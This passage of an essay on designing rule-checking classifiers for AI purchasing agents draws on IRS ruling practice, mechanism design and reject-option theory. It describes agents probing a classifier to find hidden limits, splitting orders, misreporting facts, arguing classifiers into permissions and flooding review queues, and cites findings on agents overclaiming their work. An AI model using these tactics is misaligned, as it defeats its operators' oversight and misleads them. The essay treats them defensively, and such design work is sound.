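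Revealing the number is a problem when it is a proxy for something else. The finance department may have picked 11 days because orders that far apart usually meet separate needs. Once agents know the number, they can split a single need into two orders and wait 11 days between them, so the gap no longer indicates whether the needs are separate. Keeping the number secret helps little if agents can work it out with five questions. It would be better to write the rule about the need itself and use the gap only to choose which pairs of orders a person should check.

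Probing can also reveal the classifier's mistakes, even when the rule is published. If the classifier wrongly permits 2% of forbidden acts, an agent that asks about 50 different forbidden acts will find one wrong permission on average. It can then use that permission repeatedly and share it with other agents.

### What a ban would cost careful agents

An agent plans by comparing alternatives. If it needs $12,000 of supplies, it could seek approval for a single order, buy half now and see whether it needs the rest, rent some of the equipment, or look for a cheaper supplier. It can't choose sensibly until it knows which of these need approval. A taxpayer who has to settle on one plan before asking the IRS can pay a lawyer to compare the options first. The agent may have only the classifier, and without an answer it has to guess. The agents in the café and shop experiments described earlier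 were bad at guessing rules they hadn't been told.

In fairness, a company that expects agents to follow a rule should also let them find out what the rule requires, and it should encourage them to ask before acting. Much of what looks like probing is an attempt to learn the rule in order to follow it.

A ban is also easy to evade. An agent that would get no answer if it wrote "I am considering a second order on the 12th" could instead write "I will place a second order on the 12th", get a ruling, and then change its mind. The ban would catch only agents that describe their plans honestly. If developers train agents on how often they finish their tasks, the agents may well learn to present every idea as a firm plan. The IRS has some protection against this because applicants submit their facts under penalty of perjury, but that threat does little to deter software.

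These objections rule out a general ban on hypotheticals for a classifier. Because hypotheticals can leave out relevant facts, the classifier should word its answers carefully. It should also limit series of questions to guard against probing.

Even the IRS is less strict in practice than its rule. If a request is likely to get an unfavourable ruling, IRS staff tell the taxpayer whether minor changes would produce a favourable one, though they won't suggest precise changes that would materially alter the deal. The taxpayer learns something about similar deals, but only after bringing a real one. A classifier could do the same for an agent with a real purchase to make.

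### Telling planning from probing

A single request gives a model almost no evidence of whether the sender is probing, since "May I place the second order in 12 days?" reads the same whatever the motive. The model therefore probably can't turn away only the probers, as an operator might want.

A series of requests is more informative than a single one, but it can still fail to distinguish an honest agent from a prober. An honest agent that needs its supplies quickly would ask the same five questions in the table as a prober, because that is the fastest way to find the earliest permitted date. The difference is whether the two orders really meet separate needs, which the questions don't show.

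If probing were rare, even a good detector would mostly flag honest agents. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 are probing, and that the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 50 honest agents along with the nine probers, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. An operator should measure these rates on its own traffic before using a detector to refuse requests. It could have some test agents plan real purchases and instruct others to find the limit, then check how often the detector tells them apart.

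### Screens that do not depend on motive

**Proof of a real task.** The IRS will meet with a taxpayer before a formal request only if the taxpayer gives their name and intends to apply. It generally also asks for a draft of the request or a detailed written description of the transaction. If no request follows, it may tell the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns and give them its views.

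A classifier could require the number of an open purchase request and look it up in the company's system. This would stop agents with no purchase to make from probing the classifier to learn its rules. It wouldn't stop agents with a real purchase to make, and it would be useless if agents could create purchase requests themselves.

**Limits on similar questions.** The operator could cap the number of questions that differ only in one detail, such as the gap. Even a low cap gives limited protection, because the agent in the example above needs only three answers to learn that 12 days is permitted, which is one day longer than the true minimum. A cap on each agent is weaker still, because five agents can ask one question each and share the answers. The operator should count questions by purchase and by company.

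A more effective restriction is to make the agent submit all its alternatives at once. The halving method works because each question depends on the previous answer. If an agent has to choose five gaps in advance, the best it can do is divide the 30 possible limits into six ranges of five days. To be certain of finding the exact limit, it would need to ask 29 questions in one batch. Honest agents lose little, since they wanted to compare only a handful of options anyway. A second batch would undo most of the protection, so the agent should get one only when a relevant fact, such as the supplier's delivery date, changes in the company's records.

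The IRS charges a fee for rulings and generally keeps it. When it declines to rule, it may refund the fee after considering how much time its staff spent on the request. The FTC charges nothing and still refuses hypotheticals, so an authority can discourage them without charging a fee.

A fee for each query to the classifier would fall mostly on the wrong agents. A careful agent that asks about each of its 200 purchases a year would pay 200 times, while a prober would pay five times and reuse the result all year. Within a single company, the fee would only move money between departments.

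When a request doesn't qualify for a ruling, the IRS may send a non-binding information letter, which points out a well-established principle of tax law without applying it to the taxpayer's facts. A classifier could likewise answer further variants of a request with only a principle, such as "Orders that meet a single need count together, however far apart they are." An honest agent would learn what matters, without a prober getting a number to work with. This is little help to an agent that already knows the principle but is unsure how it applies, so the classifier should still rule on the first batch of variants before answering this way.

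These screens work best together. The purchasing agent gives the number of its open purchase request and lists up to five ways of buying the supplies, and the classifier rules on each. For any further variants, the classifier gives the general principle instead of a ruling. The FTC generally does not let an applicant withdraw a request merely because an unfavourable opinion is coming, and the operator should likewise keep every question on record, including those about plans the agent dropped. The finance department can then compare the questions with the orders that followed. If an agent had a single $12,000 need on file from the start, asked about several gaps between orders, and then placed two orders at the shortest permitted gap, the department has good grounds for investigating.

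## Ruling on facts the agent reports about itself

The company's records can show whether a purchase request is open, but often not what the purchase is for. Suppose the purchasing agent now writes that its two $6,000 orders are for separate projects. The company permits both orders if this is true, but if it is false, the agent has split a single $12,000 purchase. The classifier has to decide whether to rule when the agent's statement is its only evidence.

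### How the IRS rules on unchecked facts

The IRS routinely bases its letter rulings on the applicant's own statements of fact, which it calls representations, and usually checks them only if it later audits the return.

Some of its rules make taxpayers careful. If an attached contract contains an important fact, the taxpayer must also include that fact in a written analysis of how the facts bear on the issue. The taxpayer must declare, under penalties of perjury, that the request "contains all the relevant facts" and that they are true to the best of the taxpayer's knowledge and belief. A lawyer may sign the request but not this declaration. For a company, the signer must be an officer who knows the facts personally and whose job is not limited to obtaining the ruling. Any later change to the request needs a new declaration.

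The threat of perjury discourages lies, but a taxpayer who makes an honest mistake also loses the ruling's protection if a controlling fact, meaning one that the ruling depended on, was wrong or missing. The IRS also revokes a ruling retroactively if the facts had materially changed by the time of the transaction.

An agent's circumstances can change within hours, so a ruling may soon stop applying. The purchasing agent may get permission for a second order on Monday, and on Thursday the company may cancel one project and give its supplies to the other. The ruling then no longer covers the second order, even though the agent told the truth on Monday. A classifier should therefore list the facts each ruling depends on, so that the agent can check them again just before it acts.

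### Opening a closed area

A representation can also allow the IRS to rule on a request that its no-ruling list would otherwise bar. The IRS will not decide whether a taxpayer is engaged in a trade or business, but the same entry allows a request that relies on the taxpayer's representation that it is, or on evidence such as financial statements. The IRS then assumes that the taxpayer is engaged in a trade or business and rules on what follows, such as the treatment of an expense.

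The classifier can do the same with the entry drafted earlier, which excludes from rulings any pair of orders where the agent half expected the second when it placed the first. If an agent states that it did not foresee the second order, its case falls outside the entry, and the classifier can give a conditional ruling, which holds only if the stated facts are true.

Ruling on what the agent reports is useful only if the agent reports a fact rather than the answer to the question being ruled on. If the agent could report that "these orders do not count as one", the classifier would just repeat the agent's own verdict. The classifier should ask for a fact that somebody can look up, such as "the manager of the second project requested the pumps on 9 March".

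The IRS is less willing to take a taxpayer's word about motive. Its entry on contracts meant to get around the limit on classes of stock makes no exception for a taxpayer who simply represents that the purpose was innocent. That seems sensible, since accounts can show whether a business was active, but there is far less evidence to show why someone signed a contract. If a question the IRS won't rule on is only one part of a larger deal, it may accept the taxpayer's stated view of that question and rule on the rest, or it may decline.

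### Who can confirm what the agent reports

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' accounts of failed delegation, 10.3% of the accounts involved an agent that misstated what it had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. Both percentages are shares of cases where something went wrong, so an operator can't use them to judge how often agents misreport. They also concern finished work, where an agent can consult its own log, whereas a request for a ruling describes a plan.

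How the classifier should respond depends on who else could confirm the fact:

| Who can confirm the fact | Purchasing example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier, from records the agent can't edit | Amounts, dates, supplier, project budgets | Look it up and rule |
| Another person | Whether a project manager asked for the pumps | Rule conditionally, and drop the condition once the manager confirms |
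| Only the agent | Whether it planned both orders as one purchase | Replace the purpose with conditions that someone can check later; if none will do, decline or escalate |

If the classifier can look up a fact, it has no reason to rely on the agent's report of it. Before certain risky commands, Anthropic's coding classifier now receives facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved changes. This was Anthropic's main fix after the safety firm Apollo Research found attacks that the classifier missed. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

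When another person confirms a fact the agent reported, the confirmation should state that fact and come from someone who knows it independently. A signed approval may not meet this standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a digital signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a human intended the particular act that followed. A manager who signed off on "equip the laboratory" has not confirmed that the laboratory needs $6,000 of pumps. Confirmation from a second agent is weak evidence if that agent only repeats what the first one reported. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

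**Purpose.** *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes following a rule from acting on an intention. A system can predict whether a purchase will exceed a budget and later confirm whether it did. It can also estimate what a user intended, but no later observation will show whether the estimate was right. The paper recommends reporting a pass or fail on the rule and a separate score for intent that is clearly marked as uncertain. The paper is about the intentions of human users, but an agent's purpose is at least as hard to confirm, because the agent's explanation is just more text from the same model.

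Some designs make purpose easier to assess by tying it to a record. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent as what the user asked for in a recorded request, without reference to mental states. *EPISTEME* (2026) makes a coding agent declare each command's type and reason, then compares the declaration with what the command changed. That comparison can expose an agent that declares it is only reading files and then alters them, but it can't show that a stated reason was the real one.

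Agents often write down their plans before acting, which people seldom do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes this plan from the log of what the agent did and the report it writes afterwards. If the purchasing agent's plan from last week lists $12,000 of supplies for a single laboratory, the agent's story about two projects is probably false. A plan written before the agent had any reason to please the classifier is better evidence than a statement written to get a ruling. Plans will probably become less reliable evidence once agents learn that the classifier reads them.

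For the two orders, the classifier looks up the amounts and confirms that both projects exist, but it does not try to judge the agent's purpose. It rules "permitted if each project's manager separately asked for the supplies, and each project uses only its own order". The finance department can check both conditions afterwards.

### When silence is bad news

An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on this problem among sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises the result that a firm has a strong incentive to disclose its product's quality, because rational customers will assume the worst if it doesn't.

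Suppose five agents have each placed two orders, and each holds a project file. Anyone who read the files would put the chance that an agent's orders meet separate needs at 10% for the first agent, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for the others. Each agent can withhold its file but can't forge one, and each wants its chance to look as high as possible.

If no agent shows its file, the classifier can only assume the average, 50%. The agents at 70% and 90% do better by showing theirs. That lowers the average among the silent agents to 30%, so the agent at 50% shows its file as well. The remaining two, at 10% and 30%, average 20%, so the agent at 30% also has a reason to show its file. Only the agent at 10% gains nothing from disclosure, and the classifier can now identify it by its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

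It depends on the classifier knowing that every agent has a file. Suppose instead that 50 of 100 agents have no file, and that their orders meet separate needs half the time. The other 50 have files, ten at each of the five levels. Agents at 10% and 30% can now keep quiet and pass for agents with nothing to show:

chance of separate needs, given silence = (50 × 50% + 10 × 10% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 70 ≈ 41%

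The agents at 50% and above still disclose, since being judged at 41% would make them look worse than they are. But disclosure stops there, so 20 agents with bad files get the benefit of the doubt. The operator can restart it by requiring every project to keep a file, so that no agent has an innocent reason for lacking one. The IRS gets a similar effect by requiring all the relevant facts and revoking rulings that rested on an omission.

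Language models follow this logic only in part. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model, the sender, describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver, which could check a few of the claims. Using a single pair of models, they then varied what the receiver could check. When it could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When it could check everything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped inventing claims but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's judgments were best with full checking and worst with none.

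Those were older models, and the main version of the game charged the sender a little for each claim, which may explain some of the omissions. Still, an operator that introduces fact-checking should expect more omissions and make the important fields required.

### When agents can stretch the truth a little

Checks on what agents report often catch large lies and miss small ones. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied this case in 1986 under the name "partially verifiable information". They showed that, with such checks, some outcomes can be achieved only by rules that lead some agents to lie.

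Suppose the company permits a second order only if the need for it arose after the first order went out. Agent A planned both orders together, so its need for the second arose the same day the first went out. Agent B's need arose five days later, and agent C's ten days later. The classifier prompts each agent to report how many days after the first order the need arose, and its check catches a false answer only if the answer is off by more than a week.

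If the classifier permits every agent that reports five days or more, A can report five and be permitted. If it requires ten, A can't claim that many without getting caught, while C qualifies honestly and B qualifies by exaggerating by five days. Every agent then gets the outcome the company wanted, but only because B lied. A rule that works with honest reports can't achieve this, because it would have to permit B at five days, and A could then report five too.

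This breaks what economists call the revelation principle. When agents can claim anything, if some rule can achieve an outcome, so can a rule that gives everyone a reason to be honest. With partial verification, that may no longer hold. Green and Laffont identified the condition under which it does, which *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls the Nested Range Condition. It requires that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can also pass as C. The example fails this condition because A can't pass as C.

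An operator could in theory exploit the gap by demanding ten days and letting B exaggerate. That would be a bad idea, because agents would learn that answering honestly in B's position gets them refused. The best rule may also be impractical to find. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding it is NP-hard when the revelation principle doesn't hold, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when there are only two possible outcomes and all applicants want the same one, as with a classifier whose agents all want to hear "permitted".

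Changing the evidence is better. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents and assumes certificates that an agent can withhold but can't counterfeit. Such evidence satisfies the condition, so the operator loses nothing by rewarding honesty. If the project system stamps each need with the exact date it arose, A can't produce a five-day gap, and the classifier can permit B on a truthful answer.

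Bergemann and colleagues add that an agent acts after it reports, so a rule must also deter agents from misreporting and then disobeying. For example, the purchasing agent could invent a second project, obtain permission for it and send both deliveries to the same laboratory. The conditional ruling above therefore covers how the projects use the supplies as well as who asked for them.

### Classifiers that ignore the agent's explanation

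A well-written explanation from a language model may persuade the classifier even if it contains no evidence, a difficulty that the theory leaves out. Anthropic dealt with this by hiding the explanation from its coding classifier, which sees what the user wrote and the actions the agent attempts, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. The company reasoned that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the step.

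The company compared this design with the alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly requested. A weakness of the chosen design is that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

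An advisory classifier can't go this far, because the agent's description is the request, but it can still separate facts from advocacy. The agent could fill in a form with the amounts, dates, projects and names of the people who asked for the supplies, and the classifier would rule on the form alone. Any extra fact would need a pointer to a record or to a person who can confirm it. Agents need some way to add facts because the form won't have a field for every unusual case, such as an emergency repair.

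The IRS, by contrast, requires applicants who favour a particular answer to explain their grounds. It also strongly encourages them to disclose authorities on the other side, and may refuse to rule if it asks for either and gets no reply. Its readers are specialists who can look up the law. An operator can test whether its classifier handles arguments as well by running past requests with and without the agent's arguments, then comparing both sets of rulings with the finance department's decisions. If the arguments mostly turn correct "forbidden" rulings into "permitted" ones, the operator should withhold them from the classifier.

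### Who pays for a false statement

When a taxpayer's ruling is invalidated because a fact was wrong, the taxpayer owes whatever tax was due all along. An agent has no money, so if its ruling is invalidated for the same reason, someone else has to bear the loss.

When one company runs both the agent and the classifier, deciding who bears the loss from an agent's false statement is mostly a matter of budgets. The company has already paid for the supplies, and its finance department can charge the cost to the team that runs the agent. The question is harder when the agent and the classifier belong to different organisations. A reasonable division is for each side to pay for the losses it could have prevented. The agent's owner chose the agent and can read its logs, so it should bear losses from statements that the classifier's operator had no way to check. The operator should bear the loss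 if it could have looked up the fact and didn't. The two should agree on this before the first ruling, and each ruling should state which facts the classifier checked.

The owner could also provide the signature that an agent can't meaningfully give. Under the IRS model, the signer would be a manager who knows the projects and has duties other than getting orders approved. Asking that manager to sign every request would defeat the purpose, since people approve routine prompts almost automatically. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approved 97% of such prompts. The manager would give more attention to signing each large order individually and the rest together once a month.

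The operator still needs to discourage the agent itself from making false statements. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) studies when checking can replace payments, which is relevant to an operator that can't fine anyone. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models another substitute, in which an agent's conduct affects what it is allowed to do later. An agent whose statement proves false could lose access to conditional rulings and have to supply records or a manager's confirmation each time. This deters only an agent that takes its future permissions into account, and one that starts every session without memory may not. But the restriction also limits the damage from an agent it doesn't deter, provided the operator applies it to every copy running with the same model and instructions.

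All of this requires someone to discover the falsehood. If the finance department checks a random tenth of conditional rulings, it has a 10% chance of catching a single false statement. An agent that makes 20 of them has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of escaping detection. Random checks therefore work well against a habit of making false statements, including one that many copies of an agent share. They offer little protection against a single lie that costs the company a lot of money, so the classifier should confirm the facts before it permits any purchase that the company could not easily reverse.

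Suppose a check finds that both of the purchasing agent's orders went to the same laboratory. The condition failed, so the department treats the orders as unapproved and returns what it can. If the agent invented the second project, its later statements need a manager's confirmation. If a project manager entered the wrong delivery address, the department can still rely on the agent's statements, although the orders still need approval.

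## Setting the point at which doubt stops a ruling

Even when every fact in a request has been verified, it may be unclear how the rule applies. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order $9,800 of shelving, and the supplier charges another $400 for delivery. The company requires approval for orders above $10,000 but has never decided whether delivery counts towards the limit. From similar cases, the classifier estimates a 90% chance that the finance department would allow the order without approval. It can rule "permitted" and accept a 10% chance of being wrong, or it can pass the request to a finance manager.

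The IRS expresses its cut-off in words, such as "reasonably certain". A classifier needs a number, and the usual way to find one comes from Chow (1957), who worked on machines that recognise characters and can reject one that is too unclear to identify. Chow gave weights to errors, rejections and correct answers, then looked for the decision with the lowest expected loss.

### Chow's rule

For a classifier that can rule "permitted" or "forbidden", the calculation needs four quantities:

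- *p*, the probability that the act is permitted
- *A*, the cost of wrongly permitting an act
- *B*, the cost of wrongly forbidding one
- *c*, the cost of escalation, including the reviewer's time and the agent's wait

Each response then has an expected cost:

"permitted" = (1 − *p*) × *A*

"forbidden" = *p* × *B*

escalation = *c*

Escalation costs less than ruling "permitted" when (1 − *p*) × *A* is greater than *c*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *c*/*A*. It costs less than ruling "forbidden" when *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, which means that *p* is above *c*/*B*. The classifier should therefore escalate when

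*c*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*

Suppose a wrong permission is as bad as 20 escalations and a wrong prohibition is as bad as four, so *A* = 20, *B* = 4 and *c* = 1. The classifier then escalates when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95.

| *p* | Cost of "permitted" | Cost of "forbidden" | Cost of escalation | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.8 | 1 | Forbidden |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Escalate |
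| 0.90 | 2 | 3.6 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 1 | Permitted |

Wrongly permitting an act is five times as bad as wrongly forbidding one, so the classifier needs 95% confidence to permit an act but only 75% to forbid one. It has 90% confidence that the shelving order is permissible, so the order goes to the finance manager.

As escalation gets more expensive, the two ends of the range move towards each other. They meet when *c*/*B* = 1 − *c*/*A*, which gives

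*c* = *AB*/(*A* + *B*) = 80/24 ≈ 3.33

At that point *p* is about 0.83, and either ruling has an expected loss of 3.33. At every other value of *p*, the better ruling has a smaller expected loss. If the loss from escalating to a person is greater than 3.33, the classifier should therefore always rule, permitting when *p* is above 0.83 and forbidding when it is below.

The range of doubt in which a classifier should decline to rule can easily disappear in practice. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes and tried seven combinations of penalties and benefits. In four of them, declining to diagnose was never worthwhile, because the penalties for errors were small compared with the benefit of a correct diagnosis. In the combination with the largest penalties for errors, the network declined to diagnose 70% of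 the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

An operator should therefore set the costs separately for different kinds of request. If the agent can return the goods easily, *A* might be 2, and the classifier would escalate only between 0.25 and 0.5. If the payment is irreversible and *A* is 100, the classifier would need to be 99% sure before permitting it.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier can apply the rule without an exact value of *p*, as long as it knows where *p* lies relative to the two thresholds. A language model's estimate may not be good enough even for that, a problem the next section discusses.

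The rule also works poorly on unfamiliar requests. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where the right answer is unclear even for a familiar kind of case, from novelty, where the classifier has seen few or no similar cases. The shelving order is an example of ambiguity. The company's first purchase at an auction would be novel, and the classifier might give it a *p* of 0.98 because it looks like an ordinary order. The operator should send the first few requests of a new kind to a person, whatever *p* is.

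### Setting an error rate instead of a price

An operator that can't quantify the harm of a wrong ruling can set a maximum error rate for the rulings the classifier issues (selective risk), then look for the largest share of cases it can rule on (coverage) within that limit. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes this approach, called selective classification, as a trade-off between risk and coverage.

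They also studied how often a classifier must decline if it may never be wrong. Their method keeps every rule that fits the past decisions and answers only when all the rules give the same answer. In the earlier example of a hidden minimum gap between orders, suppose the finance department has forbidden a gap of 8 days and permitted one of 15. The minimum could be anything from 9 to 15 days, so the classifier can safely forbid gaps of up to 8 days and permit gaps of 15 or more, but it has to decline to rule on gaps of 9 to 14 days.

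If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of declined requests shrinks as decisions accumulate. But El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with some infinite families of rules, a classifier that is not allowed to err can be forced to decline every request. The method also assumes that one consistent rule explains all the past decisions, which is unlikely if two finance managers made them.

Most operators will accept a few errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a practical method for keeping an existing classifier's error rate below a chosen target. The operator collects cases with known answers and sorts them by the classifier's confidence. The method then searches for a confidence threshold at which the true error rate on the cases the classifier still rules on is very probably below the target, allowing for the chance that the sample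 makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

The method was tested on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. It set each threshold so that the error rate would stay below the target with at least 99.9% probability.

| Maximum error rate | Error rate on new pictures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
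| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

Each further reduction in the error rate reduces coverage by more than the last. Going from 6% to 5% leaves about another 2% of the pictures unclassified, while going from 2% to 1% leaves about another 6% unclassified.

A guarantee like this requires many checked rulings. Even if the operator tests a single threshold and finds no errors, it needs about 300 rulings to be 95% sure that the true error rate is below 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. The guarantee also covers only requests that resemble the sample, and agents may change what they send once they learn where the threshold is.

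*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same form of rule is optimal whether the operator assigns a loss to each escalation, caps the average loss from errors or fixes the share of cases the classifier rules on. The classifier should find the answer with the lowest expected loss and decline if that loss is above a threshold. The operator can therefore start from whichever of these three numbers it can best defend.

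Capping the overall error rate is riskier, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Such a classifier might escalate only at probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85. It would then permit the shelving order at 0.90, although the expected loss from permitting it is twice the loss from asking. The operator should set separate caps for wrong "permitted" and wrong "forbidden" rulings.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

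Chow's rule, as applied above, assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop this assumption in an approach they call learning to defer. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should decide these cases itself despite its low confidence, and defer to the doctor on illnesses the doctor knows well. A fixed penalty for escalation is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every request.

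For the purchasing classifier, let *e* be the chance that the reviewer decides wrongly, and assume it is the same whether the act is permitted or forbidden. Escalation then costs

*c* + *e* × [(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *B*]

With the same costs as before, the range narrows quickly:

| Reviewer's error rate | Escalate when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 and 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.54 and 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.69 and 0.89 |
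| 35% or more | Never |

A finance manager who is wrong 10% of the time should still see the shelving order, but one who is wrong 20% of the time should not, because the classifier would do better by permitting it.

If a reviewer approves everything, escalation is useless at any value of *p*, because the company pays for the review and gets the same result as if the classifier had ruled "permitted". Testers in Anthropic's experiment came close to this, catching only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

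*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a simple way to decide when to defer. The classifier answers the question, a second model predicts whether the expert would get it right, and the system leaves the decision to the classifier or the expert, whichever is more likely to be correct. Developers can get better results by training the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier concentrates on cases the expert handles badly. An operator that can't retrain its classifier can use the method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

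All of these methods require data on the reviewers' error rates. The operator could have the finance director decide a sample of escalated requests a second time, with no time limit and without seeing the first decision. The error rates may well differ by topic, and if they do, the thresholds should too.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 requests a day and escalates 12% of them. If one person can review 60 requests a day properly, the company needs 20 reviewers:

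10,000 × 0.12 ÷ 60 = 20

Twenty is the bare minimum, because if 1,300 escalations arrive one day instead of 1,200, the extra 100 stay in the queue until an unusually quiet day.

With only 15 reviewers, the company can handle 900 escalations a day, and the queue grows by 300 each day. After 20 working days, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits nearly seven days. By then, some agents will have abandoned their purchases and others will have gone ahead without an answer.

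Delay adds to *c*, so *c* rises as the queue grows, and the classifier should then escalate less. If *c* doubles to 2, the range of *p* that it escalates shrinks from 0.25–0.95 to 0.5–0.9, and at *c* = 3 it is only 0.75–0.85. If 900 of the 1,200 daily escalations have a *p* between 0.5 and 0.9, setting *c* to 2 cuts escalations to 900 a day, which the staff can handle. The classifier rules on the other 300, each with an expected loss between 1 and 2, which is modest compared with the loss from a queue that never stops growing.

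Chow also solved a version of the problem in which the share of rejections has a fixed limit, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). That version suits an operator that knows how many requests its staff can review but not what each review costs.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, update the threshold continuously. Their system works out the cost of one more escalation from the current backlog, including the extra waiting it causes later. It escalates when

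chance that the model is right < 1 − cost of one more escalation ÷ cost of an error

In tests on medical exam questions, a system that ignored the queue did just as well as the method when experts could answer each escalated question before the next one arrived. When the experts were slower, the system had to take the queue into account to keep costs down.

Any operator learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case. If the model looks reliable on a few early cases of some kind, the system may stop escalating such cases and never discover that the model is less reliable than it looked. To guard against this, Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A simpler safeguard is to send reviewers a small random sample of confident rulings.

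Agents can exploit a threshold that depends on the queue. An agent seeking permission for a request with a *p* of 0.92 could flood the reviewers with doubtful requests until the classifier stops escalating at that level. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a design that would make this harder. An institution caps its total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week, and gives each verified submitter an allowance. Submissions beyond the allowance take a second path, which imposes a burden on the submitter for each one. For a purchasing agent, that burden could be getting a signature from the manager who owns the agent. The second path also has limited capacity, so it can develop its own queue.

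A company might instead ask its 15 reviewers to handle 80 requests a day each. In theory that would clear the queue, but the decisions would probably get worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day has 50. Their system tracks how many cases a person has handled and gives more of the later ones to the AI. It outperformed methods that assume constant human accuracy, although the tests used simulated fatigue curves to generate the human decisions.

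If increasing reviews from 60 to 80 raised the error rate from 10% to 20%, the classifier should escalate only between 0.69 and 0.89, according to the table above. Many of the extra reviews would not have been worth doing. Keeping the daily limit and letting *c* rise is usually better.

### Safety Sentry

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, July 2026) reports the most detailed test of a three-way decision for AI agents. It tests a small language model, also called Safety Sentry, that classifies each step an agent proposes as one to execute, refer to a human or refuse.

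The researchers built nine workplace services, including email, health records and password management, and had agents carry out tasks on them. They added steps from five public test sets and kept the email service for a separate test. The remaining data had 9,203 labelled steps, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled each step independently, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

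The instructions gave five grounds for "ask": a missing detail that matters for safety, unclear authority, an ambiguous target, a situation nobody has checked, and a single irreversible action with a large effect. The last applies even if someone has authorised the action on paper. In Chow's terms, it reflects a high *A* rather than a mid-range *p*.

Safety Sentry gives each of the three decisions a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it compares only the other two:

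*q* = P(execute) ÷ [P(execute) + P(ask)]

The system executes the step if *q* is at least the threshold τ and otherwise asks. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 20% for "refuse". Then *q* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, so the system would ask with τ set to 0.68 and execute with τ set to 0.5. The operator can adjust τ without retraining, and doing so doesn't affect refusals.

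This formula compares "execute" with "ask" and ignores the probability of "refuse". If the probabilities are 50% for "execute", 5% for "ask" and 45% for "refuse", *q* is 0.91 and the system executes the step, despite an almost even chance that it should have refused. With costs like those in the purchasing example, Chow's rule would escalate. An operator can't use 0.95 from Chow's rule as τ, because *q* estimates whether "execute" is a better label than "ask", not whether the act is permitted.

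Chen and colleagues report two error rates for a system's choice between executing a step and asking about it. The over-ask rate is the share of steps the system should have executed but asked about. The under-ask rate is the share it should have asked about but executed.

| Model | Correct decisions | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Share of steps correctly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.9% | 6.7% | 80.1% | 20.1% |
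| Gemma-3-4B | 41.0% | 16.1% | 75.6% | 19.4% |
| Ministral-3B | 51.7% | 13.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 57.3% |
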